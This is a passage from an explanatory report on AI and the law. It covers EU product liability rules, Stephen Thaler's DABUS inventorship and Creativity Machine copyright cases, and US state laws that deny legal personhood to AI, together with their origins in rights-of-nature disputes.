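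The Commission adopted only part of this plan. The AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022, would have helped victims prove negligence claims in national courts. Courts could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some circumstances, presumed that a proven fault had caused the system's harmful output. These measures addressed Parliament's concern that victims cannot see how complicated machines work. They would not have helped a victim when nobody was at fault, and the Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review.

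In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw even this modest proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year, over Voss's objections. Negligence claims over AI therefore still fall under each member state's own law, which is the fragmentation that Parliament had wanted to avoid in 2017.

### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to replace the 1985 one. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Robots sold before then stay under the old rules.

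If Marta buys her robot after that date, Jonas is in a much better position. Software, including AI, now counts as a product. When a court decides whether the robot was defective, it must consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. The manufacturer can no longer defend itself by arguing that the defect appeared later if it came from software or updates within its control. Jonas can ask the court to order disclosure of evidence, and if technical complexity makes his case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the robot was defective or that the defect caused the scald.

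One gap from 2017 remains, because manufacturers can still, in most cases, avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. The 2019 experts wanted to abolish this defence for new digital technologies, but lawmakers kept it and allowed member states to depart from it within limits. Jonas could therefore still lose if nobody could have discovered that the robot would behave as it did, which is close to the case that originally troubled Parliament. How often this happens will depend on how strictly courts read the defence.

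The directive does not require manufacturers to insure their robots either. It permits member states to use or create compensation schemes but does not oblige them to, so if the manufacturer is insolvent, Jonas depends on whatever scheme his country has. The fund Parliament proposed in 2017 would have been most useful in that case.

The worry about contracts has hardly been addressed. The expert group, the 2020 resolution and both directives dealt almost entirely with harm to people and property, rather than with machines that negotiate and buy. Only human beings can claim under the new Product Liability Directive, and they can claim for injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. If an AI agent ordered goods from a European wholesaler and the invoice went unpaid, the wholesaler would have no claim under the directive. It would have to find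 the agent's user and sue under national contract law.

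## What happened when AI was named as an inventor or author?

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years, in return for publishing how it works. An application normally has to name the inventor. From 2018 the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler filed applications around the world that named a machine as the inventor. South Africa granted him a patent, and a judge in Australia ruled in his favour but was overturned on appeal. Every other patent office or court that has ruled on the question has rejected the machine as an inventor.

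The cases are the closest this subject has to an experiment, because one applicant made much the same request in more than a dozen legal systems.

### What Thaler asked for

Thaler calls the machine DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience" (US court papers have "Science" in place of "Sentience"). He says it devised a food container based on fractal geometry and a light that could serve as an emergency beacon, both without human help. The applications named DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the person entitled to the patent.

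Thaler's request to name DABUS as an inventor was much smaller than a request for personhood. DABUS would not have owned anything, and Thaler never suggested that it was a legal person. The Australian judge who ruled for him said that an AI inventor could neither apply for a patent nor hold one, according to Mondaq's *Patents inventors can be inhuman*. Thaldar and Naidoo (2021), in *AI inventorship*, describe such a system as "a special species of legal object that has the ability to invent".

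Thaler would still have lost in the United States even if Congress had made DABUS a legal person, as a company is. Companies can own patents, but US courts had already said that they cannot be inventors.

In his US paperwork, Thaler treated DABUS as more than an object. He made the inventor's sworn statement on its behalf and filed a document that purported to transfer its rights to him. In Britain he argued instead that he owned whatever his machine produced, just as the owner of a cow owns its calf.

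### The results

| Authority | Decisions on DABUS as inventor |
|---|---|
| South Africa | Patent office granted the patent, July 2021 |
| Australia | Federal Court judge ruled for Thaler, July 2021; full court reversed the ruling, April 2022; High Court refused a further appeal, November 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Patent office refused, December 2019; Supreme Court agreed, December 2023 |
| European Patent Office | Refused, January 2020; its appeal board agreed, December 2021 |
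| United States | Patent office refused, April 2020; Federal Circuit agreed, August 2022; Supreme Court declined the case, April 2023 |
| Germany | Federal Court of Justice confirmed that only a human being can be an inventor, June 2024 |
| Japan | Patent office refused, October 2021; Intellectual Property High Court agreed, January 2025; Supreme Court dismissed the final appeal, March 2026 |
| South Korea | Patent office refused, 2022; a court agreed, June 2023 |
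| India | Patent office refused, April 2026; appeal pending |

The litigation has continued through 2026. SOFTIC, a Japanese software information centre, reported the end of the Japanese case on 4 March and hoped that legislators would settle the matter. In India, Thaler has appealed to the Delhi High Court, according to Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India's DABUS Position*. The Artificial Inventor Project, which publishes the applicants' own record of the cases, lists appeals in Canada, South Korea, China, New Zealand and Brazil. It notes that in February the European appeal board upheld the refusal of a further application, split off from an earlier one. Pinsent Masons reported that a similar attempt in Britain failed in the High Court.

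The project's record lists South Africa, Germany and Switzerland as places that have granted a patent, but Germany and Switzerland did not follow South Africa in accepting DABUS as the inventor. The German courts let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. A Swiss court also rejected DABUS but allowed Thaler to be named as the inventor.

### The South African grant

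South Africa's Companies and Intellectual Property Commission accepted the application for the food container on 24 June 2021 and published the grant in July, according to IPWatchdog's *DABUS Gets Its First Patent in South Africa Under Formalities Examination* (2021). The office checks that an applicant has filed the right forms, but it does not carry out substantive examination of whether an invention is new and inventive enough to deserve a patent. Courts decide those questions if someone later challenges the patent. A commentator in Intellectual Property Magazine (2021) therefore warned against reading the grant as approval of AI inventors, since the office might never have considered the issue.

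South Africa's lack of substantive examination only partly explains the grant, though most accounts treat it as the reason. The British, American and European offices had not reached substantive examination either when they stopped Thaler's applications. They objected to what he had written, or failed to write, about the inventor in his paperwork. South Africa's office could have refused the application on its forms alone. IT-Online similarly calls substantive examination irrelevant to the dispute.

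Two South African patent lawyers think the country's patent office should have refused Thaler's application, which named the AI system DABUS as the inventor. In Spoor & Fisher's *DABUS the rise of the inventive machines*, they report that the relevant words were struck out on the form for explaining how an applicant acquired the invention from its inventor, and that Thaler filed no other proof of his right to apply. They also think the Patents Act excludes machines, because it calls the inventor "him" and a "person".

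Thaldar and Naidoo defend the grant, whether or not the office intended it. They argue that South African courts interpret laws in light of their purpose, that the Act does not define "inventor", and that patents exist to promote innovation, including innovation by machines. They also dispute the European Patent Office's argument that an inventor must be able to hold rights. They point out that if a human inventor dies before anyone files the application, the applicant must still name the dead person, who can no longer hold rights. This is a good reply, but it does not show that something that was never a person can be an inventor.

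Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor* pointed out that the grant can be challenged in the South African courts, but no court there appears to have ruled on it.

### The Australian ruling and its reversal

The first reasoned judgment in favour of an AI inventor came on 30 July 2021, two days after South Africa published its grant. Justice Beach of the Australian Federal Court observed that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher", and that such nouns can describe a person or a thing. The Australian Act did not define the word. Beach also thought that leaving a machine's inventions without protection would defeat the Act's purpose, and used ordinary property law to give those inventions to the machine's owner.

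The full Federal Court reversed the ruling less than nine months later. After looking at the history of the legislation, it held that an inventor must be a human being. The High Court then refused to hear Thaler's appeal because it did not think the case was "the appropriate vehicle" for deciding the questions of principle.

The Australian High Court's hesitation points to a weakness in the whole series of cases, since no authority established that DABUS had invented anything by itself. The British office took Thaler's account at face value, and the UK Supreme Court thought this was entirely proper. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) contrasts this approach with the Australian High Court's. The US patent office did not dispute Thaler's account either. The courts were answering a legal question about the machine as Thaler had described it.

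### How the British and American courts reasoned

The UK Supreme Court's five judges ruled unanimously that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. Lord Kitchin concluded that sections 7 and 13 allowed no other reading. Section 7 limits patents to the inventor, which the Act defines as "the actual deviser of the invention", and people whose claim derives from the inventor's or from some other rule of law. Section 13 requires applicants to name the person or persons they believe to be the inventor, and Thaler had named no person within the 16-month time limit.

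According to the summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the court also rejected the argument that Thaler owned his machine's inventions just as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The court held that this rule applies only to tangible property, which an invention is not, and that section 7 of the Patents Act 1977 lists the only routes to a patent.

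Lord Kitchin wrote very little in his judgment about what machines can do. He wrote that DABUS had "generated" a "technical advance", because saying that it had "devised" an "invention" might prejudge the case. The only fact he needed about DABUS was that it was a machine and not a person, which neither side disputed. *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (Lambert, 2023) records that he also set aside the question of whether the law should protect what AI systems produce, while acknowledging that rapid progress in AI might have made it more important.

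Lord Justice Birss, the only British judge who would have allowed Thaler's appeal, still accepted that only a person can be an inventor and that DABUS was not one. In the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller General of Patents Trade Marks and Designs* (2021), he thought Thaler had met the requirements of section 13 by honestly stating his belief that there was no human inventor, and that it was not the office's role to judge whether he was right.

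The American decision, the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), depended even more on a single word. Since 2011 the US Patent Act has defined the inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. The three judges noted that "individual" ordinarily means a human being, and that Congress lists individuals separately from companies when it defines "person". The Act also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". The judges saw no need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. An inventor must swear to believing that he or she is the original inventor, but the judges expressly left open whether an AI system can form beliefs.

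Neither court decided that machines cannot invent. Parliament or Congress could reverse the result by amending the definition of an inventor, without contradicting any court finding about AI.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Thaler also tested copyright law with a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused to register it, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal.

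The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the D.C. Circuit had a harder task in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) than the Federal Circuit had. The judges inferred the meaning from the rest of the Act. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The Act also refers to an author's widow, nationality and signature, and it requires joint authors to intend to combine their contributions. The Copyright Office had also required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act.

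This method relied more on assumptions about machines. The judges wrote, without citing evidence, "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." But that claim supports only one of their seven points about the text, and they said that none of the features they listed was essential to authorship. For example, married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even though the law did not let them own copyrights, so being unable to own property cannot by itself disqualify the Creativity Machine. The judges' argument works only if the provisions, read together, describe a human being.

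Thaler also pointed out that companies can be authors. The Act says that whoever hires a creator is "considered the author", and the judges took "considered" to mean that a human must create the work before the company can be treated as its author.

On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the court, had urged it to decline, while outsiders on both sides of the debate had asked for a ruling (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). The refusal leaves the lower court's decision in force but does not endorse its reasoning, and the justices can take up the question in another case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court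 Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

### Inventions that nobody can patent

Thaler's best argument, which he made to the American judges, is that patents for AI inventions would encourage both innovation and disclosure. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a quieter valve and gets a finished design that she would never have thought of. If no human invented the valve and a machine cannot be named as its inventor, nobody can truthfully sign the patent application. Her company may then keep the design secret, or decide that it is not worth testing because competitors could copy it.

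The Federal Circuit called the argument about incentives speculative and said it could not override the statute's text. In the copyright case, the D.C. Circuit replied more fully that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that the people who use them still have an incentive because they can claim the works they make with AI's help. Lord Kitchin similarly said that Thaler's case might have ended differently if he had claimed to be the inventor and DABUS his highly sophisticated tool. The European appeal board knew of no case law that would stop the owner or user of a device from naming himself as the inventor.

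That answer covers most inventions today, but not the valve, at least in the United States. The patent office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool but still requires a human inventor (Brooks Kushman, 2026). Under US law that person must have conceived the invention, and asking for a quieter valve hardly counts. The engineer might do better in Germany, where prompting the machine was enough for Thaler to be named as the inventor. The US Copyright Office has refused to register AI-made images in a comic book even though a human claimed to be the author.

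The rule also rewards applicants who exaggerate their role. Thaler lost because he insisted he had contributed nothing. A less candid applicant with the same machine could probably have obtained the patent, though a competitor might later have had it cancelled for naming the wrong inventor. This problem will grow as AI systems do more of the inventing. The courts were right that legislators have to solve it, but legislators could give the patent to the machine's owner without calling the machine an inventor.

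### Why no office followed South Africa

More than five years after South Africa's grant, no other patent office has accepted DABUS as an inventor. Thaler cited that patent to the Federal Circuit, but the judges wrote that the South African office "was not interpreting our Patent Act" and that its decision did not alter their conclusion.

The office published no reasons, so nobody elsewhere, not even a sympathetic judge, could adopt or test its reading of the law. Beach's judgment was more useful in this respect, and Thaldar and Naidoo relied on it to defend their own country's grant until the appeal court overturned the judgment.

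South Africa's grant also came after the British, European and American offices had refused, and those refusals had more influence. When South Korea's patent office rejected DABUS in 2022, it cited similar conclusions by major patent offices and by American and British courts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Still Premature" KIPO Declares AI Inventions and Patent Applications 'Invalid'*.

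Other countries had little to gain by copying South Africa. Naming a machine as the inventor gives a business no advantage over naming a person, except in the rare case where no person qualifies. A South African patent is also valid only in South Africa, so Thaler could not use it to stop anyone from making the container in London or Tokyo. By contrast, a company can usually register in one country and do business in others, so a new kind of company can operate in countries whose legislators never approved it.

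## What do US state laws against AI personhood say and do?

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have laws under which AI is not, or may not become, a legal person. No AI system in those states was a person beforehand, so the laws mainly affect later decisions. A Utah court or city that treated an AI system as a person would now break state law, whereas North Dakota and Tennessee only defined "person" for their statutes. Bills in Ohio and Missouri would go further. Ohio's, for example, would set rules for who owns what an AI system earns and who pays for the harm it does.

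Published counts of these laws differ, partly because writers mix the different kinds. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the law professor Matthew Liebman counts only Idaho's and Utah's as bans and treats North Dakota's as a definition. In his Regulatory Review article *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, counts at least nine states with laws or bills. The article lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but it became law in April 2026.

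### Where each measure stands

In the table, a "definition" excludes AI from the legal meaning of "person", a "prohibition" forbids granting AI personhood, and a "broad" bill adds rules on areas such as marriage, property and liability. The last column gives the status at the start of December 2026.

| State | Measure | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | Prohibition | In force since 1 July 2022 |
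| North Dakota | HB 1361 | Definition | In force since 12 April 2023 |
| Utah | HB 249 | Prohibition | In force since 1 May 2024 |
| Tennessee | SB 837 | Definition | In force since 23 April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Prohibition | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | HB 469 | Broad | In a House committee since 2025 |
| Missouri | HB 1462 (2025) | Broad | Not enacted |
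| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Bills with Utah's list | Prohibition | Not enacted |
| Kentucky | Proposal by Rep. Adrielle Camuel | Not yet clear | Announced September 2026 |

Oklahoma came closest to becoming the fifth state with such a law. After the House vote, a Senate committee recommended the bill in April, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The last action recorded in LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) came on 21 April, when the bill was placed on the Senate's general order, the list of bills waiting for a floor vote. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the sponsor, Cody Maynard, said in June that his three AI bills "got caught up in the Senate" and that he might bring back new versions of some of his ideas.

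Ohio's bill had three committee hearings in October and November 2025. The Alliance for Secure AI testified for it, and the technology industry group TechNet testified against it, according to Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025). A year later, the Ohio General Assembly's status page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, still showed the bill in committee. Ohio's two-year session ends at the end of 2026, so the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it within weeks.

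Camuel's proposal in Kentucky would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The legislature can consider the proposal when it meets in January. Congress has passed no law on AI personhood.

### Leaving AI out of the word "person"

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* amends the general definition of "person" that applies throughout the state's code. The term now "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". The North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023) describes the change as a clarification.

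Tennessee's definition of "person" excludes AI along with "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". The Senate passed the bill 26 to 6 and the House passed it 93 to 2, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

A definition like this takes effect through other statutes. For example, if a Tennessee law lets "any person" apply for a licence and a developer applies in the name of an AI agent, the clerk can now cite the definition to refuse. The clerk would almost certainly have refused before April 2026 as well, so the new law mostly makes the refusal easier to justify. It rules out the agent as the party responsible for its actions, but does not settle who is responsible.

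A definition also does not forbid anything. Liebman notes that North Dakota's law, as passed, does not prohibit a grant of personhood. If the legislature later made some AI systems persons for a particular purpose, that specific law would normally prevail over the general definition. Because the definition governs only the words of statutes, judges also keep whatever power they had to develop the common law (the rules that courts build up case by case).

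The North Dakota Legislative Assembly considered prohibiting AI personhood but chose to define "person" instead. Under an earlier draft, AI, animals, corporations and government bodies could not "be granted personhood in the state or any right personhood entails". That draft needed a separate clause to protect the companies and municipalities that were already legal persons. The definition avoided this problem by listing organisations and governments as persons.

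Tennessee also narrowed its bill. As introduced, it defined "human being" to include an embryo from fertilisation onwards, and also defined "life" and "natural person". A Senate amendment in April 2026 removed everything except the sentence on machines, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The law firm Orrick's tracker gives the right effective date but still summarises the version that the Senate discarded, so readers may come across the incorrect claim that Tennessee excluded AI from the legal meaning of "life".

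### Forbidding anyone to grant personhood

Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) bars AI, nonhuman animals, parts of the environment and inanimate objects from being "granted personhood" in the state. The section does not define personhood or specify who must comply. It is in a chapter on the parties to civil lawsuits, so a court would probably read it primarily as a rule about who can sue.

Laws against AI personhood can easily cover more than intended, as Idaho's first draft did. It denied personhood to "animals", which include human beings, and to "inanimate objects", which arguably include companies. Liebman reports that within a week the sponsor returned with a version that inserted "nonhuman" and a clause protecting municipalities, companies and other entities that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. The clause does not protect new kinds of entity that Idaho creates after that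 date, though a legislature that created one would presumably make its status clear.

Utah's law is more tightly worded. Under Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing. The list starts with AI and includes bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include the courts, the legislature, local governments and agencies that make rules or decide cases. A private company may still call its chatbot a person, but that doesn't bind anyone else.

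The ban constrains city councils, agencies and courts more than it constrains the legislature. A council cannot pass an ordinance that lets an AI agent own property, an agency cannot allow it by regulation, and a judge cannot extend the common law to an AI system. The ban also names the legislature, but one legislature generally cannot bind the next, so a later one could repeal the ban or make an exception by an ordinary majority. The opening words, "Notwithstanding any other provision of law", override only conflicting statutes that already exist. Florida passed a narrower law in 2020 that barred local governments from recognising legal rights in nature and left the question to the state. That law did not mention AI.

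The scope of Utah's ban is less clear. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of a person other than an individual, which could mean the whole set of rights and obligations or any one of them. If a Utah city copied Virginia's rule and gave delivery robots the rights and responsibilities of pedestrians, the ordinance would be lawful under the first reading, because the robots still could not own property or sue, but would break state law under the second. During the committee hearing, Senator Michael Kennedy took the first view. He thought the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to function without making it a person. The campaigners who later sued Utah took the view that granting a single right is enough to violate the ban.

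The narrow and broad readings of Utah's law reflect the disagreement between the bundle view of personhood and the view that a single right makes a person. Under the narrow reading, Utah's public bodies could experiment with registers, compulsory insurance or court powers over an ownerless AI agent's money. A lawyer advising a cautious city would probably assume the broad reading.

### Other states and federal law

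Utah's ban on *recognising* AI personhood also covers personhood granted in other states. If Nevada made an AI system a legal person and the system tried to sue in Salt Lake City, a Utah court would have to turn it away. Idaho's law does not mention recognising personhood, though a judge might well read "granted personhood in the state" to the same effect. North Dakota's and Tennessee's definitions do not address status granted elsewhere, so they would not settle the question.

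Federal constitutional law would limit the Utah rule, because states must generally honour the final judgments of one another's courts. If a Nevada court had already awarded an AI system 50,000 dollars, Utah would probably have to enforce the award, even though its own courts could not have heard the claim. Judgments from other countries' courts do not have this protection. No state has created this conflict so far.

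State laws cannot change federal ones. Tennessee's definition does not affect who counts as an "individual" under the US Patent Act, and the courts decided Thaler's American patent case on the meaning of that word. If Congress made some AI systems persons for a federal purpose, federal law would override the state bans to that extent. State law can still matter in federal courts, whose procedural rules often rely on it to decide whether a party has the legal capacity to sue.

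Whether a ban on personhood for AI systems also reaches a company run by AI is a separate question, because the company is already a legal person.

### The challenge to Utah's law

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings court cases on behalf of animals such as chimpanzees and elephants, sued Utah over H.B. 249 in January 2025 with co-plaintiff Joel Ban. The law's list of affected entities includes AI, but the case was not about AI. The group's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argued that the law was vague and unconstitutional on its face. The plaintiffs mainly objected that legislators had dictated a legal conclusion to the courts. The group's Jake Davis wrote in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* (2025) that the legislature cannot stop judges, including future ones, from interpreting the law. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to decide whether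 animals have rights.

The obvious problem with that argument is that legislatures often replace judge-made rules with statutes. The argument would be stronger if a Utah court read the ban as blocking claims under the state constitution, because an ordinary statute cannot block those claims.

The plaintiffs' more concrete argument was about pet trusts, the enforceable trusts in which Utah lets people leave money for an animal's care. They argued that anything with at least one legal right is a legal person, so a pet is a person for the limited purpose of its trust. They said the ban had therefore abolished lawsuits to enforce these trusts without providing another remedy, violating the constitution's guarantee of open courts.

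In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025), the Utah Attorney General's Office responded to the plaintiffs' pet trust example by arguing that, if the ban really threatened such trusts, someone in a dispute over one would have a better claim to sue than an advocacy group. The plaintiffs did not allege a direct injury of their own. They relied on a doctrine that let Utah courts hear matters of great public importance anyway, which the legislature had just voted to abolish from 7 May.

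The state's lawyers also wrote that the law "merely codifies a long-standing principle", that it takes away no existing rights, and that it has no enforcement mechanism requiring the governor or attorney general to act. They had an interest in making the law look harmless, but their description is accurate for AI. Even before the law took effect on 1 May 2024, nobody in Utah could have gone to court and had an AI system declared a person.

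The trial court dismissed the case on 8 May 2025, the day after the change to the rules on standing took effect. Liebman records that it did so on justiciability grounds, meaning it found the dispute unfit for it to decide and did not rule on whether the ban was constitutional. The Regulatory Review describes the challenge as pending, but there is no sign of an appeal. The constitutional question remains open, and a family dispute over a pet trust may be more likely to settle it than a lawsuit about AI.

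### Ohio's broad bill

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would have much more immediate effect than any of the enacted laws. It opens by declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". It would deny them any form of legal personhood and bar anyone from considering them conscious or self-aware. An AI system could not be a spouse or domestic partner, serve as a director, officer or manager of a company, or own any property, including digital assets. Any attempted marriage or company appointment would be void. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* has a similar opening and a similar rule on marriage.

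Most of these provisions repeat what the law already implies, since something that is not a person cannot marry or own a house, but the rules on money and harm could change the result of a lawsuit. Thad Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, told Route Fifty (*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025) that courts should find "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

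The bill is loosely drafted in places. Assets that an AI system generates would belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation", but three different people often do those things. If Ana's purchasing agent started trading on its own and made $10,000, the money could go to the company that trained the model, the firm that sold Ana the agent, or Ana, and the bill has no rule for choosing among them.

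The liability rules have a similar problem. The "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" would be responsible for any direct or indirect harm from the system, even if somebody had misused it. Read literally, this would make Marta pay for the scald in the earlier example although she had followed the care robot's instructions, and Jonas would not have to prove that anyone was careless. But another section provides that inadequate supervision "may constitute negligence", which would seem unnecessary if owners were liable regardless.

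Developers would be liable only for defects, under ordinary product liability principles. Yet the definition of "owner" covers anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" an AI system, and a developer creates one. A claimant's lawyer would argue that the developer was therefore an owner and liable for everything. The developer's lawyer would reply that this reading makes the separate rule for developers pointless. Ohio's courts would need years to settle the question, though legislators could fix it with a few words.

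One section deals with companies set up to absorb losses. A victim could hold the parent company or main stakeholders behind an AI business liable by showing, for instance, that they had deliberately underfunded it to avoid paying damages. This would help people such as Jonas more than unpaid suppliers, because the section applies to breaches of the bill's own rules, and a company that fails to pay for coffee machines has broken a contract instead.

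The bill also contains duties that have little to do with personhood. Owners would have to maintain proper oversight of systems that could affect welfare, property or safety, and report incidents that cause death, serious injury or major property damage. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability. These provisions would bind companies directly, which helps explain why a technology trade group opposed the bill.

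### Federal pressure on state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and it threatened to withhold some federal grants from states with such laws. The order did not mention personhood, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. By June 2026 the White House had given no sign that it had taken a state to court or withheld any money under the order, HPPR reported.

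The laws in force are poor targets for such a challenge, since defining "person" places no burden on AI companies. Maynard made a similar point about his Oklahoma bills, which did not try to regulate businesses' use of AI. Tennessee enacted its law four months after the order. Ohio's oversight and reporting duties would be more vulnerable, although the White House has said it will not challenge state laws that protect consumers.

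Congress could override state AI laws, which the order cannot do. The administration has asked it to override those that conflict with the administration's policy, and a bipartisan House draft drew heavy criticism from both parties in June. Whether such an act would override personhood bans would depend on its wording. A clause covering state laws that regulate AI developers would leave Idaho's and Utah's bans in place, but one covering any state law "relating to" AI might not.

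### Laws without an expiry date

Rost objects in The Regulatory Review that each of these laws closes the question of AI personhood permanently. None has a sunset clause, which would make the law expire unless the legislature renewed it, and none requires anyone to review the science. They also treat today's chatbots the same as whatever exists in thirty years. Rost agrees that legislators should stop companies from shifting blame onto software, but thinks they could do so with laws limited to ten years. Alternatively, the laws could require a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science of AI minds had materially changed. Britain did something comparable for animals by setting up a committee that advises Parliament on which of them are sentient.

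The evidence for rushing to protect AI systems instead is modest. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers and puts their median estimate of the odds that AI will have inner experience within ten years at between 25 and 30 percent. Rost concedes that such numbers do not demand precautionary laws, but objects that nothing in a ban makes it easier to correct if it turns out to be wrong.

A legislature can amend or repeal a ban on AI personhood by an ordinary vote, so these laws are not necessarily permanent. North Dakota and Tennessee both rewrote their bills heavily before passing them, and Ohio's has stalled. The four laws in force deal with legal status, not consciousness. Idaho and Utah also deny personhood to rivers, and Utah denies it to weather. A legislature can deny an entity personhood and still protect it from harm, as every state does with dogs.

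The reply that a legislature can repeal such a law is weaker in practice than in principle, because someone has to take the time to do it. Maynard is limited to eight bills a year, and few legislators would use one of them on the legal standing of software. Rost points to a 1996 act that barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. The act did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years. The comparison is a stretch, as Rost partly admits, because the agency had a budget to protect and the personhood laws do not affect research funding.

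The objection is strongest against Utah's ban, which binds the courts. Unpopular claimants have often relied on judges because they could not win a vote, but Utah's courts cannot grant AI personhood unless legislators change the law. The objection is weakest against Tennessee's law, whose definition leaves judges free to develop the common law.

A sunset clause would do little harm in either state. If the ban lapsed because nobody remembered to renew it, AI systems would return to their earlier status as property. But an accidental lapse of Ohio's bill would also remove liability rules that injured people might be relying on. Its drafters could avoid this by putting an expiry date only on the declaration that AI is not sentient.

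## Why have bans on AI personhood spread between US states?

The bans grew out of a dispute over whether rivers, lakes and animals should have legal rights. From 2022, legislators who opposed such rights included AI in their lists of things that could not be legal persons, and legislators in other states copied those lists. From 2025, new sponsors wrote bills specifically about AI because they worried that companies would blame software for harm or that people would marry chatbots. There is little evidence that anyone in these states was trying to make an AI system a legal person.

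### Rights for lakes and rivers

Rights of nature laws and rulings treat rivers, forests or ecosystems as holders of rights. They usually let guardians or local residents go to court on nature's behalf, as a parent can for an injured child. Tamaqua, a borough in Pennsylvania, passed an ordinance of this kind in 2006, and Ecuador wrote such rights into its constitution in 2008. American campaigners have worked mostly through towns and counties, according to Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement*. State legislatures can override the local laws they win.

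In 2014 about 400,000 people in Toledo, Ohio, could not use their tap water for several days because of toxins from algae in Lake Erie. Campaigners thought governments had failed to control the pollution that feeds the algae, so they proposed a Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which 61 percent of voters approved in February 2019 (WOSU, *Federal Judge Rules Lake Erie Bill Of Rights Unconstitutional*, 2020). The measure gave the lake rights to "exist, flourish and naturally evolve" and let any resident sue a business that violated them. Farm and business groups warned of costly lawsuits. A farm partnership sued the day after the vote and won a year later (Hall and Essman, *Case watch*, 2020).

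In July 2019, before the judge had ruled, Ohio's legislators added a clause to the state budget under which "nature or any ecosystem" has no standing, or right to bring a case, in any Ohio court. The state's manufacturers had lobbied for the clause and called it "a big win" in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Budget Halts Enforcement of Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2019).

In 2020, Florida's legislature unanimously passed a large water bill that included a ban on local governments granting legal rights to nature. Voters in Orange County approved rights for their waterways anyway, with 89 percent in favour, but the courts blocked the measure because the state law overrode it.

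Like Florida's law, the Ohio clause did not mention AI. Supporters of both wanted to protect farms, factories and building projects from lawsuits, and no one was suing businesses in the name of a computer program.

### How AI joined the list

Idaho was the first state to add AI to a personhood ban. Liebman records that Tammy Nichols, who sponsored the 2022 bill, told senators the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared animal personhood would hurt its business. She also told a committee, "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences," according to the Associated Press' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, but that speech was mostly about access to natural resources.

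The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group that rates bills, supported Nichols, arguing that property rights include the right to own "animals, natural resources and technology". This may be the best explanation for why AI is on the list, since the bill protected people's control over things they own, including software.

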